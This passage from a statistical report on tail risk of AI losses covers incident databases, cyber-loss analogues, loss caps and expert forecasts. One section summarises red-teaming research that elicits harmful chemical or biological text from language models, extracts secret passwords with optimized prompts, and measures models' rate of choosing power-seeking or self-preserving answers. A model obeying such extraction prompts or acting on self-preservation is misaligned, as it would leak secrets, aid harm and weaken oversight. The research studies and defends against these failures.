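Perrier recommends finding such parameters and keeping them away from their critical values, and this advice doesn't depend on any of the above. A loss of any size requires crossing the threshold, so limiting the chance of a crossing also limits the chance of a loss.

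### What incident databases record

The causes of AI losses don't determine which family of distributions the tail belongs to, so we turn to records of incidents. Several public databases collect AI incidents, and some are large. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) describes the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which held 1,498 incidents on 10 June 2026. The largest group, 567 incidents, involves malicious actors, and another 314 involve failures and limitations of AI systems.

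The tracker rates each incident from 0 to 5 on ten kinds of harm, including physical, financial and environmental. Each kind has separate ratings for direct, indirect and inferred harm, which makes 30 ratings per incident and 44,940 in total. For direct financial harm, 1,166 incidents have a rating of 1, and only 10 have a rating of 5.

These numbers can't show the shape of the tail, because the ratings are ordinal. A 5 is worse than a 4, but the scale doesn't specify how much worse. Squaring every loss and moving the boundaries between ratings to match would leave every incident's rating unchanged, but would halve the exponent of a power law. Replacing each loss x with e^x would also preserve the ratings, but would turn a Gaussian tail into a lognormal one. The ratings alone are therefore compatible with any family of distributions. If an analyst could attach dollar ranges to them, standard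 tests for binned data could be used.

Giudici and colleagues apply the Gini index, which economists normally use to measure income inequality, to how unevenly incidents are spread over rating levels. Environmental harm has the highest index on their main measure, 0.46, because its ratings are heavily concentrated at low levels. This doesn't mean that a few disasters cause most environmental harm, and they caution that a higher value doesn't by itself indicate greater severity.

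Databases also contain only the incidents that somebody reported. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined three databases and counted 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026. More than two thirds came from an OECD monitor that groups news reports, and the organisations that provided or deployed the systems reported fewer than 2%. Allmendinger and colleagues also note that the databases define incidents differently. The paper labels each incident by risk type, who suffered the harm, where the harm arose and who was responsible, but not by the size of the loss.

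Selective reporting can make the tail exponent of recorded losses differ from the true one. If a loss of size x enters the record with probability r(x), the recorded density is proportional to r(x)·f(x), where f(x) is the true density. Nobody has measured r(x) for AI losses, but suppose it grows like √x because journalists prefer large losses, and the true tail has α = 1.4. The recorded losses then have an exponent of 0.9, which suggests an infinite mean although the true mean is finite. The bias disappears above the size at which nearly every loss becomes public. It reverses if companies settle their largest losses confidentially, since r(x) then falls as losses grow.

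The recorded tail also depends on how incidents are counted. Allmendinger and colleagues count an ongoing episode, including the lawsuits that follow, as one incident. A database with a separate entry for each affected company would record a shared fault as thousands of moderate losses, and the large combined loss would not appear in its tail.

### Dollar amounts

As of October 2026, no published study appears to have fitted a distribution to dollar losses from AI. Xu and colleagues collected something close to the necessary data, a set of 31 public events, but used them as "monetary anchors" to check whether the losses in their simulations were of a plausible size. They say that the anchors show the scale of losses but not their frequency, and that closed claim histories for AI agents don't yet exist.

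The losses range from $812, for the Air Canada chatbot, to $2.3 billion, for the 2024 cyberattack on the payment company Change Healthcare. Only two of the 14 events described individually involve modern generative AI or chatbots: the Air Canada case and court filings with invented citations, which led to a $5,000 penalty. Most of the others are data breaches, ransomware attacks and software failures. The largest loss from automated decisions is the $460 million that the trading firm Knight Capital lost in 2012 through a faulty software deployment.

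Ten of the 14 amounts in this list exceed $100 million, and applying the Hill formula to these ten gives an exponent of α̂ = 0.66 with a standard error of 0.21. This exponent has no value as an estimate for AI, because Xu and colleagues chose the events to cover a wide range of sizes, none of the ten largest events involves a modern AI system, and some of the amounts are company projections or disputed claims.

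Xu and colleagues use assumed losses in their simulations. For agents doing financial work, the assumed mean of $501,000 is the mean of a lognormal with μ = 12 and σ = 1.5. Under that lognormal, a loss as large as Knight Capital's would happen about once in 17 million claims, even though Xu and colleagues use that event to anchor the upper tail of financial losses. Expert reviewers accepted 295 of the 300 economic labels they checked, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the review can't confirm the size of the losses.

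*An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach* (2025) also works in dollars without fitting past losses. In one example, an analyst supplies a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum for each component of the loss. The maximum is $8,000 for lost productivity and $14,000 for fines and judgments, so no event can cost more than $22,000. A simulation of annual losses gives a mean of $55,884. Because the results are unstable at both ends, the method cuts them off at the 10th and 90th percentiles, which removes the tail. The method may be adequate for a yearly budget, but it can't describe extreme losses.

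The closest thing to a fitted tail for AI losses uses severity scores. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) studied the severity of errors by 21 open-weight language models. A stretched exponential fitted best for 13 models, a truncated power law for four and an exponential for four. Neither a pure power law nor a lognormal fitted best for any model. The paper uses "heavy-tailed" only to mean that higher scores become rarer more slowly than they would under an exponential across its eight positive severity levels, because a bounded scale can't support claims about how the tail behaves as severity grows without limit.

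What these results imply about losses depends on how much the loss grows with each point on the scale. Exponentially distributed scores imply exponentially distributed losses if each point adds a fixed dollar amount, but power-law losses if each point multiplies the loss by a fixed factor, as each point of earthquake magnitude multiplies the energy released. In the multiplicative case, a stretched exponential distribution of scores would give losses a tail heavier than any power law, if the distribution continued beyond the top of the scale.

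### Whether severity is rising

Trout and colleagues see signs that the tail is thickening. They write that the worst incidents appear to be getting more severe, from the invented refund policy of 2022 to lawsuits over wrongful deaths and the unauthorized practice of law in 2025 and 2026. They attribute this to models' capabilities improving faster than their reliability. Many of them work for insurers or for the AI underwriting company that led the work, so they know the market well but also have a commercial interest in how people see this risk.

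Larger records are weak evidence of a heavier tail, because the largest of n losses grows with n even if the distribution never changes. For a Pareto distribution, it grows in proportion to n^(1/α). The incident index that Trout and colleagues cite rose about fourfold from 2023 to 2025. That increase alone would make the largest loss in a year about four times as large if α = 1, sixteen times if α = 0.5, and about three times under the lognormal in the three-model example.

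The rise from the $812 refund case to a lawsuit over tens of millions of dollars is much steeper than this. But these are well-known cases, which may not be the largest of their years. The comparison is also between an amount a tribunal awarded and one a plaintiff claims.

A better test would measure the share of each year's incidents with losses above a fixed amount, such as $10 million. An increase in that share could mean that all losses had grown by the same factor, which leaves a Pareto's α unchanged, or that the tail had become heavier. With a heavier tail, the share above $1 billion rises by a larger factor than the share above $10 million. Too few incidents have dollar figures to make this comparison yet. The argument that capabilities are improving faster than reliability is a reason to expect larger losses, but not a reason to expect one of these changes over the other.

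### Borrowed distributions

Without data on dollar losses from AI, analysts can borrow a distribution from something similar. Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, describes two ways to do this. The first uses the distribution of an existing automated process but, with a small probability ε, draws from a generalized Pareto distribution with positive ξ instead. Experts choose ε and ξ. The second assumes that the AI system initially behaves exactly like the process it replaces, then re-estimates the distribution as data arrive.

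A simulated delivery business illustrates the method. It forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them, first without AI and then with AI at every stage. In one of two simulations, AI lowers the average total cost from 13.0 to 11.8 but raises the average of the worst 5% of outcomes from 50 to 63. Perrier concludes that AI typically lowers average outcomes but makes tails heavier. The heavier tails follow from the inputs, which include a small chance of extreme failure only for the AI systems. The average does not fall in the other simulation, where full use of AI raises it from 39.6 to 43.9.

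One of the inputs also shows that a heavier tail can make little difference. The AI forecaster's ordinary errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 10, and 2% of its errors come from a lognormal meant to represent extreme failures. The lognormal errors average 3.7 in size, compared with 8 for the ordinary errors, so the errors meant to be extreme are usually smaller. They are more common than ordinary errors only above a size of about 46, and fewer than one error in 100,000 is that large.

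The method is useful because the analyst has to write down ε and ξ, so others can criticise them. Correcting them with data is slow. If ε is 0.02, a thousand failures would include about 20 from the tail component, and even if the analyst could identify all 20, the estimate of ξ would have a standard error of over 20%.

Cyber losses are the most obvious stand-in for AI losses, because they also involve software, attackers and shared suppliers, and have a longer record. But studies disagree about their tail. *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks* (Maillart and Sornette, 2010) found that the number of personal identities lost per breach followed a power law with α = 0.7 ± 0.1. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) fitted a lognormal to the sizes of data breaches in a popular public data set.

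The two studies also reach different conclusions about the trend. Edwards and colleagues found no increase in the size or frequency of breaches over a decade, and attributed the apparent increases to the heavy tail. *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016) fitted a power law with an upper limit and estimated that α fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. Without the upper limit, the probability that a breach above the threshold is at least a thousand times the threshold would be 0.008 with α = 0.7, 0.02 with α = 0.57 and 0.08 with α = 0.37.

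Studies disagree about the distribution family partly because Maillart and Sornette described the tail of breach sizes, while Edwards and colleagues described breaches of all sizes. Studies of city sizes disagree in the same way and for the same reason. Likelihood-ratio tests could distinguish the families only with several hundred large breaches, or more if σ is large.

Counts of stolen records also have to be converted to dollars. If the cost of a breach grows as the 0.75 power of the number of records, an exponent of 0.7 for records becomes 0.93 for cost. Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, avoided this conversion by using the costs of cyber events from a database of operational losses. They fitted a generalized Pareto to costs above a threshold and modelled the "cyber risks of daily life" separately. This method doesn't settle the choice of family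 either, because a lognormal can also give a positive ξ at practical thresholds.

Even a reliable cyber exponent might not apply to AI. If harm grows until someone stops it, α is the rate of stopping divided by the rate of growth. If AI agents double the speed of an attack and the response gets no faster, α halves, for example from 0.7 to 0.35. If defenders also use AI to respond twice as fast, α stays at 0.7. Analysts who apply a cyber exponent to AI assume that this ratio stays the same.

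### Systemic attacks that the record has missed

Past losses probably under-represent systemic attacks, which hit many organisations through a shared weakness. Such attacks are rare, so a record can easily contain none. If the chance of an attack is 2% each year, there is a 67% chance that a twenty-year record contains none. Twenty years without an attack would rule out only annual probabilities above about 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

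A record can also hide the full size of a systemic event by listing losses company by company. Xu and colleagues list the 2017 NotPetya attack as separate $300 million losses to the shipping company Maersk and the delivery company FedEx. They list the 2024 CrowdStrike outage as a $500 million loss to Delta Air Lines, although it disrupted many other companies too. The loss to one company is the right unit for an insurer with a single policyholder, but a government or an insurer that covers many companies needs the total for the event.

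Estimates of the largest possible loss have the same weakness. Wheatley and colleagues estimated a maximum breach size of about 200 million records, using data up to 2015. Yahoo later disclosed that a 2013 breach had affected all 3 billion of its accounts. That breach wasn't yet in any public record when they made their estimate.

Attackers also respond to incentives, so past frequencies may not last. Nagaraj and Lee argue that a model shared by many organisations is an attractive target, because the attacker's gain grows with the number of users while the cost of the attack may not. If so, systemic attacks become more likely as more organisations adopt the same few models, and an estimate based on losses from when they used more varied software would be too low.

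This objection provides no estimate, so analysts who accept it have to set the probability and size of a systemic attack by judgment, which past losses can do little to correct. They can still use past losses to forecast ordinary incidents, and add the systemic attack as a separate component with a stated probability. In the table of shared faults, that probability accounted for most of the forecast at $5 billion under either distribution family.

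## Forecasting a model's worst failures from evaluation scores

Developers can check a forecast of a model's worst behaviour by giving the model tens of thousands of extra inputs and seeing whether the tail continues as forecast. They can't check a tail fitted to AI losses this way, because nobody has a second, larger record of losses. The checks on behaviour use a risk score for each input, such as the probability that a prompt makes the model give dangerous instructions. This score doesn't measure losses in dollars or show how much harm a failure would cause.

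Developers may test a model on a thousand prompts before users send it billions, so they need to forecast its worst failures from its evaluation scores. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) introduces a method that forecasts the riskiest inputs in deployment from the riskiest inputs in the test.

### From evaluation scores to a forecast

The method first measures each input's elicitation probability p, the probability that a response to that input shows the unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a prompt 999 times in 1,000, p is 0.001. A single response would almost certainly look safe, but p measures the small chance that the prompt works.

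The next step turns p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with p, from about −2.6 at p = 10⁻⁶ to 0.4 at p = 0.5, and has no upper limit as p approaches 1, so any extrapolated score corresponds to a valid probability.

The method then takes the ten highest scores and fits a straight line by least squares:

log S(ψ) = aψ + b

Here S(ψ) is the share of inputs that score above ψ, and a is negative. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and solving for ψ gives −(log n + b)/a, the score that one input in n exceeds. (Jones and colleagues print this formula with the sign of b reversed.) Converting that score back to a probability gives the forecast for a deployment of n inputs.

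A straight line means that the scores have an exponential tail and that log p shrinks by the same factor each time inputs become ten times as rare. Suppose one input in 100 has p above 10⁻⁸ and one in 1,000 has p above 10⁻⁶. Then log₁₀ p goes from −8 to −6, a factor of 0.75. If the line continues, one input in 10,000 will have p above 10^(−4.5), or about 3×10⁻⁵, and one in 100,000 will have p above about 4×10⁻⁴.

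Jones and colleagues expect a straight line partly because of the exponential limit in extreme value theory, though the line can still bend under that limit. They also draw an analogy to training, where the logarithm of a language model's average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. Picking the riskiest of n inputs is a little like optimizing for n steps. Neither argument shows that a thousand inputs are enough for the line to be straight, so the case for the method depends on its empirical tests.

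### How well the forecasts did

In the main test, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances. Jones and colleagues measured how likely two 2024 Claude models and their base versions were to produce a particular harmful sentence or its key word. They fitted the line to between 100 and 1,000 prompts and made most of their forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In a second test, they used 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set up a model for a job. They measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose a power-seeking, self-preserving or self-copying answer to multiple-choice questions.

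They compared the method with a Gaussian fitted to all the scores. The average errors, in powers of ten, were:

| Forecast | Line through the top ten scores | Gaussian fitted to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest p, harmful sentence | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of inputs with p above a threshold, key word | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one failure, harmful sentence | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Highest p, misaligned answers | 0.06 | 0.12 |
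| Share of system prompts with p above 0.5, misaligned answers | 1.05 | 4.10 |

For the harmful sentences, the line's forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest p in 72% of cases. If the average error of 1.7 powers of ten covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. A developer who relies on a single forecast therefore risks a very large error.

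The line's forecast was too low in 34% of cases and the Gaussian's in 72%. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

These results favour fitting the tail separately, but they don't show that the scores have an exponential tail rather than a Gaussian one. The Gaussian was fitted to all the scores and the exponential only to the top ones, so the two methods differ in their data as well as in their distribution family. A Gaussian fitted to the top scores alone might have done better.

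The tests also differ greatly from real deployments. They extrapolated by a factor of at most 1,000, but going from a thousand test prompts to a billion user prompts requires a factor of a million. Most of the misuse tests measured the probability of one exact sentence or word, because that takes only one run of the model. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for the key word. In that test, the method was right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed one half. The test and deployment inputs always came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their prompts in response to the model.

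### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, analyse why these forecasts miss. They split the error in the highest deployment score into three main parts:

forecast − actual highest score ≈ rank noise + curvature − gap from missing input types

Rank noise remains even if the scores have an exactly exponential tail. In a sample of M inputs, the method assumes that one input in M + 1 would exceed the highest score. The score's true rarity varies between samples, but averaged on the line's log scale, the score is about 1.8 times as rare as assumed. This error is smaller for lower-ranked scores, so the line rises too fast and the forecast tends to be too high. With ten scores and a deployment 100 times the size of the test, the average forecast would be right for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. This fits one application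 of the method by Jones and colleagues, in which forecasts were slightly too high and the excess grew with the length of the extrapolation.

A different rule for assigning rarities to the ten scores can remove this bias, but the scatter remains. Schwarzer and Niekum show that, for a test of 44 inputs and a deployment of 891, no forecast that scales with the top ten scores could reduce the mean squared rank noise by more than about half.

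Curvature arises when the scores don't have an exponential tail. Under an exponential tail, the score rises by the same amount each time inputs become ten times as rare. Under a heavier tail each rise is larger than the last, so a line fitted to the test scores has too shallow a slope for the rarer inputs and predicts too little. Under a lighter tail the rises shrink, and the line predicts too much. The next table draws a line through the scores that one input in 100 and one in 1,000 exceed:

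| Tail of the score | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | Line's forecast for 1 in 100,000 | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation 1 | 2.33 | 3.09 | 4.62 | 4.26 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 4.61 | 6.91 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Lognormal, μ = 0, σ = 1 | 10.2 | 22.0 | 45 | 71 |
| Pareto, α = 2 | 10 | 31.6 | 75 | 316 |

The forecast is 8% too high for Gaussian scores and less than a quarter of the true value for Pareto scores. As the test gets larger, curvature becomes small relative to the rank noise for Gaussian and lognormal scores, but never for Pareto scores.

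The third part of the error appears when deployment contains a rare, risky type of input that the test lacks. If that type makes up a share ε of all inputs, the chance that M test inputs include none and N deployment inputs include at least one is about

e^(−Mε) · (1 − e^(−Nε))

Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a test with a million prompts, a deployment with ten billion, and a type of prompt that occurs once in a hundred million. The formula gives a 99% chance that this type appears in deployment but not in the test, and deployment would contain about a hundred such prompts. The line then describes only the common inputs, and the forecast is too low by roughly the difference between the riskiest rare input and the riskiest common one. The test scores contain no information about that difference.

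### Real prompts

Schwarzer and Niekum tested forecasts on prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They scored each prompt by the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven open-weight models they tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one set of prompts, which they chose to illustrate a large error, the forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 powers of ten too low for another 2,050 prompts, only about eight times as many.

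Rank noise usually pushes forecasts up, so a heavy tail, missing types of prompt, or both must have outweighed that effect. The contrast with the earlier tests may come from the prompts, since Jones and colleagues generated all the prompts for a substance from a single set of instructions, which probably made them less varied than real conversations.

### Training a model to have a forecastable tail

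If the test inputs contain no information about a rare type, a better forecasting formula can't help. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore fine-tune the model itself. At each training step, they randomly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set. They fit the line to the test set's top scores, measure its squared errors on the deployment set's top scores, and adjust the model to reduce those errors.

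A model can also become more predictable by becoming riskier. In one run with a fixed split and no safeguard, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of failure on held-out inputs rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main version of the method therefore blocks any adjustment that would raise a score.

They tested this version in two settings with a risky type of input that was deliberately made rare. In one, a password game, a small language model has to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts contain text that an algorithm has optimized to extract it. A test set of 44 prompts usually contains none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. Fine-tuning reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold, so a typical error was nearly eight times smaller. Training the model only to lower its risk scores, or correcting the forecast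 afterwards, reduced the squared error less than sixfold.

In a gridworld, an agent moves through a simulated grid of cells to reach a goal while avoiding traps, and about 0.15% of layouts are full of traps. Fine-tuning with the new method reduced the squared error 14-fold, but ordinary training for better performance reduced it 15-fold. The new method did better only when both forecasts were corrected afterwards, with a 52-fold reduction compared with 26-fold for ordinary training.

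Part of the improvement comes from narrowing the spread of the scores, which shrinks any forecast error without making the tail straighter. On a harder version of the password game, the main method reduced the squared error 185-fold, but after an adjustment for the narrower spread, the forecast was worse than before training. Schwarzer and Niekum treat this adjustment as a diagnostic because other ways of adjusting would give different values. They also tested a version of the method that limits how far the scores can move. It reduced the squared error 4.4-fold on the harder game and 3.2-fold on the toxic prompts, and those gains mostly remained after the adjustment.

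The settings limit what these results can show. The fine-tuned language models had at most 8 billion parameters, and their risk scores covered only one word or word fragment of the response. Both main settings were artificial, and all the real prompts came from one collection. Most importantly, the training sets contained the same rare types as the held-out sets. The method can teach a model to behave predictably on a rare type developers already know about, but these tests don't show that it works for a type missing from the training set.

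### Searching for failures instead of extrapolating

Importance sampling estimates a rare failure's probability by drawing inputs from an altered distribution that makes the failure more common. It then weights each failure by the input's probability under the real distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared this approach with extrapolation, using language models of one, two and four layers. Both methods estimated how often a model's top choice for the next word fragment would be a particular one, with true probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Importance sampling did best, and extrapolating from a Gaussian fitted to the gap between the target's internal score and the highest one was barely better than guessing the same number every time.

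Importance sampling works only if the search finds inputs that cause the failure. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that for the rarest outputs the search often finds none, so the estimate is zero. Their own method, which reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, often did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, an extrapolation method that tends to overestimate could do better. Schwarzer and Niekum add that deliberately causing many severe failures may be dangerous even during testing.

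### What carries over to forecasts of losses

The logarithm of a Pareto loss has an exponential tail, so fitting this line to the logarithms of losses also fits a Pareto. The curvature result then matches the ranking of the families. A Pareto fit extrapolated far enough overestimates extreme losses if losses are lognormal and underestimates them if losses are log-Pareto. An analyst can reduce this error by fitting a more suitable family or averaging several.

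Changing the distribution family doesn't make up for a type of loss missing from the sample, because it adds no information about that loss. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that a generalized Pareto distribution can't reveal a component that the sample lacks.

In the earlier example of a Pareto with a lump, one event in a thousand was a shared fault that cost $10 billion. There is a 90% chance that a record of 100 events includes no shared fault, but an 86% chance that the next 2,000 events include at least one. An analyst who estimated the distribution of ordinary losses exactly would still understate the probability of a loss above $5 billion by a factor of six.

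A developer who suspects that an evaluation is missing a type of input can write more prompts and score them, but an insurer can't generate more disasters. To estimate how often shared faults happen, the insurer has to use information from outside the loss record, such as how many customers depend on one model and how often its updates fail.

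## Caps on losses, expected loss and the decisions that depend on the tail

Every real loss has a cap. An insurer pays no more than the policy limit, and no disaster can kill more people than are alive. A cap makes every expected loss finite, even for the distributions in earlier sections that have infinite means without one. How much the cap changes the expected loss depends mostly on the tail exponent.

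### When the cap changes the expected loss

Let H be the cap. An event that would have cost more than H then costs exactly H, so the loss is min(X, H). Its mean is the area under the survival function up to the cap:

E[min(X, H)] = ∫ S(x) dx, taken from 0 to H

For a Pareto distribution, this equals x_min + x_min[(H/x_min)^(1−α) − 1]/(1 − α), or x_min(1 + ln(H/x_min)) when α = 1. With x_min = $1 million, the means are:

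| α | Cap of $1 trillion | Cap of $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $3.0 million | $3.0 million |
| 1 | $14.8 million | $19.4 million |
| 0.5 | $2.0 billion | $20 billion |

The higher cap is close to a year of world economic output. When α = 1.5, such large losses are too rare to affect the mean. When α = 1, each tenfold range of losses adds $2.3 million to the mean, so a cap 100 times higher adds $4.6 million. When α = 0.5, the mean grows with the square root of the cap, and the last tenfold range below the cap accounts for 68% of it. An analyst who believes that α is 0.5 therefore needs a good estimate of the cap.

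A low cap makes α matter less. With a policy limit of $10 million, the insurer's average payment per event is $2.4 million for α = 1.5 and $5.3 million for α = 0.5. These differ by a factor of 2.2, compared with about 670 under the $1 trillion cap.

### Estimating a mean under a cap

Losses far below the cap contain almost no information about it. An analyst who fits a power law to them may find that α is below 1 and conclude that the mean is infinite. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, offer a way to keep the fitted tail and still get a finite mean. They first transform each loss y into

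z = L − H ln((H − y)/(H − L))

where L is the smallest possible loss. If L is tiny compared with H, a loss at 1% of the cap grows by about 0.5%, a loss at half the cap grows by 39%, and a loss at the cap becomes infinite. The transformed losses have no upper limit, so the analyst can fit a generalized Pareto distribution above a threshold L* and estimate α and the scale b. Reversing the transformation gives the mean of the original losses above L*:

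L* + (H − L*) · e^(αb/H) · (αb/H)^α · Γ(1 − α, αb/H)

Here Γ is the upper incomplete gamma function. Taleb and Cirillo call the result the "shadow mean" because it isn't immediately visible in the data.

They compare their method with two alternatives. Truncation removes all losses above H and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. An absorbing barrier moves those losses to H, as in the formula for E[min(X, H)]. With x_min = $1 million and a cap of $1 trillion, the three methods give:

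| α | Truncation | Absorbing barrier | Shadow mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $13.8 million | $14.8 million | $14.2 million |
| 0.5 | $1.0 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.8 billion |

Taleb and Cirillo write that truncation gives a higher mean than their smooth transformation, particularly when α is below 1. In the table, which uses the same α and scale for each method, truncation gives a lower mean, because it spreads the probability of losses above the cap over all smaller losses, while the other two methods keep it near the cap. The barrier is the natural choice for a policy limit, because the insurer pays the full limit on any larger loss. The smooth transformation is more plausible for war deaths, because a war that kills nearly everyone should be less likely than a barrier implies.

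All three methods need a cap from outside the loss record. For deaths, the cap can be the world's population, which *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (2020) uses for pandemics and *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015) uses for wars. For conflicts above a threshold of 145,000 deaths, the 2015 paper finds a standard deviation of 308 million deaths, three times the sample's. The sample figure is lower because no recorded war came near the cap. The paper also warns that standard deviations are unreliable for losses this variable, so the comparison is better as evidence that the record is incomplete than as a measure of the risk.

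### Value at risk and expected shortfall

The value at risk at level p is the loss that X exceeds with probability 1 − p, and expected shortfall is the average of the losses beyond it. For a Pareto distribution,

VaR = x_min(1 − p)^(−1/α) and ES = VaR · α/(α − 1)

with an infinite expected shortfall if α ≤ 1 and there is no cap.

The three-model example shows how much these measures can differ. All three models give a 1% chance that an event costs more than $100 million, so they share the same 99% value at risk per event. Their expected shortfalls are far apart:

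| Model | 99% value at risk | 99% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture of half-Gaussians | $100 million | $150 million |
| Lognormal | $100 million | $300 million |
| Pareto, cap of $1 trillion | $100 million | $1.0 billion |
| Pareto, cap of $100 trillion | $100 million | $1.5 billion |

An exceedance probability is enough when the consequence doesn't depend on how far the loss exceeds the threshold. The expected payout of a contract that pays $50 million if an incident costs more than $1 billion depends only on S($1 billion). An insurer that wants to limit its chance of insolvency needs only the probability that its losses exceed its capital. When a payment grows with the loss, its expected cost depends on the survival function over the range in which it grows. For a government that pays all losses above $50 billion, that range runs from $50 billion to the cap on losses.

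### Yes-or-no forecasts and real exposures

Nassim Taleb and Philip Tetlock made this distinction in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure* (2013). A yes-or-no bet has a fixed payoff, but a real loss can be any size, and the difference is greatest when tails are heavy. In the example above, a forecaster who gives a 1% chance of a loss over $100 million gets the same score whether the average loss beyond $100 million is $150 million or $1 billion.

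Tetlock and Taleb later disagreed about what forecasting tournaments are good for. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers argued in *False Dichotomy Alert* (2023) that tournaments were never meant to produce survival functions. They also asked how anyone could justify prioritizing rare disasters without tacitly judging their probability. Taleb and three co-authors replied in *The Probability Conflation* (2023) that expert judgment fails to capture tail risk, and that the average loss in the tail behaves very differently from the probability of reaching it.

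Asking about several thresholds narrows the gap between the bounds on the mean. The range from threshold a to threshold b adds at least (b − a)S(b) and at most (b − a)S(a) to the mean. For the Pareto with α = 1, the range from $10 million to $100 million adds between $0.9 million and $9 million, and the true contribution is $2.3 million. Above the highest threshold, the upper bound still depends on the cap.

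The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduces a dashboard, AIRO, on which four leading AI models forecast harms of different sizes. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, sees an advantage in this because people can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones. For incidents, however, the dashboard forecasts cumulative harm from many events, so an exponent fitted to these forecasts would describe total harm over a period, not the harm from one event. The dashboard also counts 100,000 deaths and $220 billion in damages as equally severe.

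### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Expected loss in dollars treats the last dollar a society owns like any other. Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) drops that assumption. His dismal theorem concerns how much consumption society should give up today for one guaranteed extra unit in the future. It depends on four premises:

1. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η), where C is future consumption as a share of today's and η is positive. With η = 2, the extra unit is worth four times as much if consumption halves and 10,000 times as much if it falls to 1%.
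2. The logarithm of C is uncertain, and people must estimate its spread from limited data. This gives even a Gaussian a power-law tail.
3. Consumption can fall arbitrarily close to zero.
4. Spending today can deliver the extra unit even in the worst outcomes.

The value of the extra unit is the average of C^(−η). If ln C is Gaussian with known parameters, C^(−η) is lognormal and its average is finite. Under the second premise, the average is infinite, as is the predictive mean of a lognormal loss with estimated parameters. Society should then give up almost everything it has for a little more consumption later.

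Weitzman didn't recommend this literally. He put a floor under consumption, tied to the value people place on survival, and showed that the answer grows without limit as the floor falls. For example, with η = 2, a one-in-a-million chance that consumption falls to a floor of 0.01% of today's level adds 100 to the value of the extra unit. If the floor is 1%, the same chance adds only 0.01.

William Nordhaus objected mainly to the first premise. Taken literally, it implies that society should pay almost any amount to remove a tiny chance of zero consumption, such as the chance of a catastrophic asteroid strike, but societies don't behave that way. In *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011), he also argued that tail events dominate a decision only under limited conditions. The rule for powers of a loss makes one condition precise. If the probability that consumption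 C falls below c shrinks like c^a near zero, C^(−η) has tail exponent a/η, so its mean is finite whenever a exceeds η. A heavy tail alone is therefore not enough for tail events to dominate. Nordhaus also pointed out that society can learn and change course before the worst outcomes arrive, though this helps less against a disaster that unfolds in days.

Robert Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) argues that possible catastrophes may justify strong action even if the tail is thin. Once the value of an extra unit of consumption has an upper limit, a thin-tailed distribution can justify more spending than a heavy-tailed one, because it can put more probability on large but not extreme losses. In the earlier example, a lognormal likewise gave a billion-dollar loss 276 times the probability that a heavier-tailed Pareto did. Pindyck adds that society faces several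 possible catastrophes, including pandemics and nuclear terrorism, and can't spend nearly everything it has on each one.

These objections remove the infinite answer, but Weitzman's practical point still holds. If the tail is heavy enough, the result of a cost-benefit analysis depends mostly on the floor, which cannot be estimated from data on ordinary losses.

### Reading an exponent off expert forecasts

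Expert forecasts could provide a tail exponent for the largest AI disasters. Extinction kills about ten times as many people as a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity. If deaths follow a power law between these two points, the larger disaster is 10^α times as rare, so

α = log₁₀(probability that AI kills a tenth of humanity ÷ probability that AI causes extinction)

The Forecasting Research Institute asked both questions in a tournament in 2022, and no later survey by the institute appears to have repeated the pair. The 169 participants included 80 superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier tournaments. A post that Hadshar wrote with the institute reports the median forecasts, from which the exponents follow:

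| Group and horizon | AI kills over 10% of humanity | AI causes extinction | Implied α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 2.0 |
| Superforecasters, by 2050 | 0.73% | 0.03% | 1.4 |
| Superforecasters, by 2100 | 2.13% | 0.38% | 0.7 |
| Experts, by 2030 | 0.35% | 0.02% | 1.2 |
| Experts, by 2050 | 5% | 1.1% | 0.7 |
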